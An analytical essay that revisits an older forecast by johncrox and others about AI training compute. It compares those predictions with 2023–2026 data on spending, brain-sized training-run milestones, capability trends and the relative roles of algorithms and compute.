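johncrox had assumed fairly steady research budgets, but AI companies have since increased their spending very quickly. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports.

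Sales paid for part of this. According to Epoch AI, the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Lenders provided much of the rest. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure investment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. A company can therefore pay for compute with revenue it expects to earn years later, which neither Carey nor johncrox had considered.

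These sums include the cost of experiments and of running finished models for customers, so they are larger than the cost of any single training run. Epoch AI, citing press accounts, reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. Even if a single run had used all $4.1 billion, it would have cost about a fifth of Carey's limit.

Anthropic alone is now spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, so Carey's rule, which sets the limit at one year's research budget, might give a limit twice as high today. If costs grew six- to ninefold a year, as they did under the old trend, doubling the limit would extend the trend by about four months.

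### The same test for today's trend

The current trend costs less to sustain than the earlier one. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Together, these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold growth. But part of that growth comes from longer training runs, and there is a natural limit to how long runs can last.

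Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that a developer who starts too early is stuck with old chips and methods, and loses to one who starts later with better ones. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts L years. If progress in chips and algorithms makes a year of training e^g times more productive with each year that the start is delayed, the result is proportional to L × e^(−gL). That is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's current estimates are a threefold yearly improvement from algorithms and 1.35-fold from chips:

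g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, so L ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

In 2022, the maximum useful length of a training run was estimated at 14 to 15 months. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the maximum around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five, doubling every six and a half months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips per run, either in larger data centres or spread across several.

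The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Some data suggest that this growth is slowing further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. For the largest runs to keep growing faster than supply, their developers will have to take a bigger share of the world's chips.

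The largest AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows for a while, because they still hold a limited share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. If those two had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. This is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's view that current trends will probably continue through 2030, though the two companies would reach the limit sooner if other developers grew as fast.

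Data on construction are mixed about whether growth is slowing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If it does, and no larger site opens first, the record will have doubled about every 11 months over that period.

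Epoch AI thinks borrowing is unlikely to be the first limit, because lenders have already shown they will finance projects on this scale. But the largest builders are running short of their own cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Once the leading developers hold most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double annually. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and if it doubled every year it would equal all of today's output in about seven years. Carey made the same argument in 2018. It puts an outer limit on the trend but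 doesn't predict when growth will slow. Compute could still grow if spending stayed flat, because companies would add chips every year and the chips would keep improving.

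## Whether brain-sized training runs brought what the post expected

Growth in training compute fell behind OpenAI's trend, but training runs still reached the sizes that johncrox had compared with a human brain. By johncrox's estimate of the brain's computing power, the 18-year milestone is about 10^25 FLOP and the 300-year milestone is about 10^26 FLOP.

### When the runs arrived

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question set for forecasters, also dates training on that scale to GPT-4 at the latest. johncrox had expected an 18-year run by spring 2024 even if the trend slowed, so the forecast came true a year early. Compute doubled about every nine months from AlphaGo Zero's level, and doubling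 every 13 months would have been enough to meet the forecast.

The forecast that runs would pass both milestones by spring 2021 applied only if the trend continued, which it didn't. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, almost four years later. johncrox's prediction for what would happen without the trend, that going from the first milestone to the second would take decades, was less accurate. It took 23 months, because developers spent more on each run instead of waiting for chips to get cheaper.

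Carey's larger estimate of the brain gives later dates. The middle row of the table uses the correct product of Carey's own inputs.

| Brain's speed | 18-year milestone | Passed by | 300-year milestone | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP/s (johncrox) | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP | GPT-4, March 2023 | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Grok-3, February 2025 |
| 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s (Carey, corrected) | 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Grok-3, February 2025 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | No known run |
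| 10^18 FLOP/s (Carey, as published) | 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Nearly, by Grok 4, July 2025 | 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP | No known run |

Grok 4, the largest known run, falls 12% short of Carey's published 18-year milestone. That is far less than the uncertainty in either number.

### Why the run cost less than $700 million

johncrox priced a 10^25 FLOP run in late 2019 at about $700 million. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. This agrees with Epoch AI's compute estimate if the chips did useful work with a third of their capacity, the same fraction that OpenAI assumed in 2018. It comes to between 54 and 60 million chip-hours. At an assumed $1 to $2 an hour, the run cost between $54 million and $120 million.

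Applying johncrox's method to a run of GPT-4's size and date shows where the difference comes from:

| Method | Cost of a GPT-4-sized run, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, with prices halving every four years | $510 million |
| The same, but $3 million for AlphaGo Zero | $150 million |
| The same, with chips delivering 49% more per dollar each year | $45 million |
| 25,000 A100s at $1 to $2 an hour | $54–120 million |

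The later date explains less than a factor of two. Whether earlier experiments are counted matters more, since Carey's $10 million included them and the $3 million did not. Faster improvement in AI chips matters about as much. Epoch AI measured the 49% rate only from 2023 onwards, so the third row is an illustration, but it supports the commenters who had told johncrox that demand would make AI chips cheaper.

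Later runs of this size were also cheap. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred that it took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Because the compute estimate comes from the cost, it isn't independent evidence about prices. But the final run is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The $700 million figure was several times too high for one run, but it would have paid for only a fraction of that research and development.

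### Progress did not slow down

Garfinkel had expected AI progress to slow fairly soon. Checking this requires a measure that covers several years, and most tests of AI become useless within a year or two because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and tests on one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

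C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume steady progress. The best models still improved at a steady 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

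Those units mean little by themselves, so Ho and colleagues related them to the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. By Ho and colleagues' formula, GPT-4's score corresponds to a time horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5's to about three hours.

In the data from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a period that includes the years just after Garfinkel wrote. Progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's capability index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without the new reasoning methods. In November 2026, Kinniment,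 Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in three of four measures, all of them weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward correct ones. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed steady progress.

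Garfinkel's forecast of a slowdown was therefore wrong, at least through 2026. That is weaker evidence against the reasoning behind the forecast, because Garfinkel expected progress to slow as a result of slower growth in compute, and compute has still grown fast enough to make training runs thousands of times larger. Nobody has yet seen what happens to progress when that growth stops.

### No jump at the milestones

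Neither milestone coincided with a visible change in the rate of progress. The index began growing faster when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, 18 months after GPT-4 and five months before Grok-3. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

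A model's capability did not depend on the size of its training run alone. GPT-4.5 belonged to the same generation of very large runs as Grok-3, but Ho and colleagues' capability estimates put it at 2.09, slightly below o1-mini at 2.16 and well below o3, a later reasoning model, at 2.51.

The timing also differed between companies. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the user nostalgebraist wrote that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's, by a similar factor of about two, came only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, whereas many people credited its use of AI agents to write code. Under either explanation, the acceleration came from a change in methods, not from reaching a particular number of operations. Reasoning methods might still need a base model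 of roughly GPT-4's size to work well, in which case the first milestone would have mattered as a precondition.

johncrox had not predicted a jump, only a hardware overhang and a wait for better algorithms. That makes the source of later gains the more important test.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released figures on the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many had used far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

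The limit of 10^26 FLOP is almost exactly johncrox's 300-year milestone. By 2026, Anthropic was advancing the frontier with runs no larger than this, even though xAI had already trained a model with five times as much compute. This looks much like the period johncrox described, in which bigger runs are possible but better methods produce more of the gains.

Kaplan's figures also separate pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. A model's pretraining "loss" measures how badly it predicts text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 12 points less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training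 with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different text and that the index scores came from different test settings, so comparisons within one company are more reliable.

These gains come partly from more compute, not only from better algorithms. Reinforcement learning uses additional training compute, and reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. johncrox's formula, Capability = Compute × Algorithms, has no separate term for the compute used to answer, so anyone who counts only training compute will credit the benefit of longer thinking to Algorithms.

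The word "most" allows exceptions. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning. In a reply, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the best Claude models owed more to scale than the headline suggests.

The disclosure matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. A threshold at that level can miss some of the most capable models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. Kaplan expected the problem to grow, writing that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run.

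### How much came from algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same ability. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms account for 53% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

Other estimates change that share considerably. Earlier research covering 2012 to 2023 found a threefold yearly gain, which puts algorithms' share at 41%. For 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found yearly gains of 16-fold to 60-fold, which would put the share between 63% and 72%. But MIRI's figures describe how quickly developers can match an existing ability, which may be easier than extending the frontier. MIRI's post forecast a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance of falling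 between twofold and 200-fold.

So algorithms contributed about as much as compute, and perhaps much more. That contradicts the most pessimistic reading of johncrox's formula, in which better algorithms would add little once spending reached its limit.

### Algorithms also need compute

Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Running experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it, even when the final run is modest. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better returns from the later stages of training. But Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included.

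Some algorithms also work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of a network for each input might save 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A researcher comparing old and new methods at the larger size would record a large algorithmic gain that was impossible without first increasing compute.

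Whitfill and colleagues turned this dependence into a model. Time horizon depends on the product of algorithms (A) and training compute, much as capability does in johncrox's formula. But algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute spent on experiments (E):

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate for algorithms that is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. The β term reflects that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Steady growth requires E^λ to rise as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of algorithms settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

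This weakens the idea that the missing breakthroughs would come even after compute stopped growing. In this model, if experimental compute stayed constant, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage every year. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model then predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the model is right, Garfinkel's slowdown has been postponed until compute growth falters.

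The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening at the top, but Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the result decisive. They also assumed that time horizons and compute both grow at constant rates. Epoch AI has since found that time horizons began growing faster, so either research compute also began growing faster or something else was improving the algorithms.

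Research labour is the obvious candidate, and the basic model leaves it out. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI researchers could change much more because their number could grow far faster than a company's staff. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. In one model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling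 both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress.
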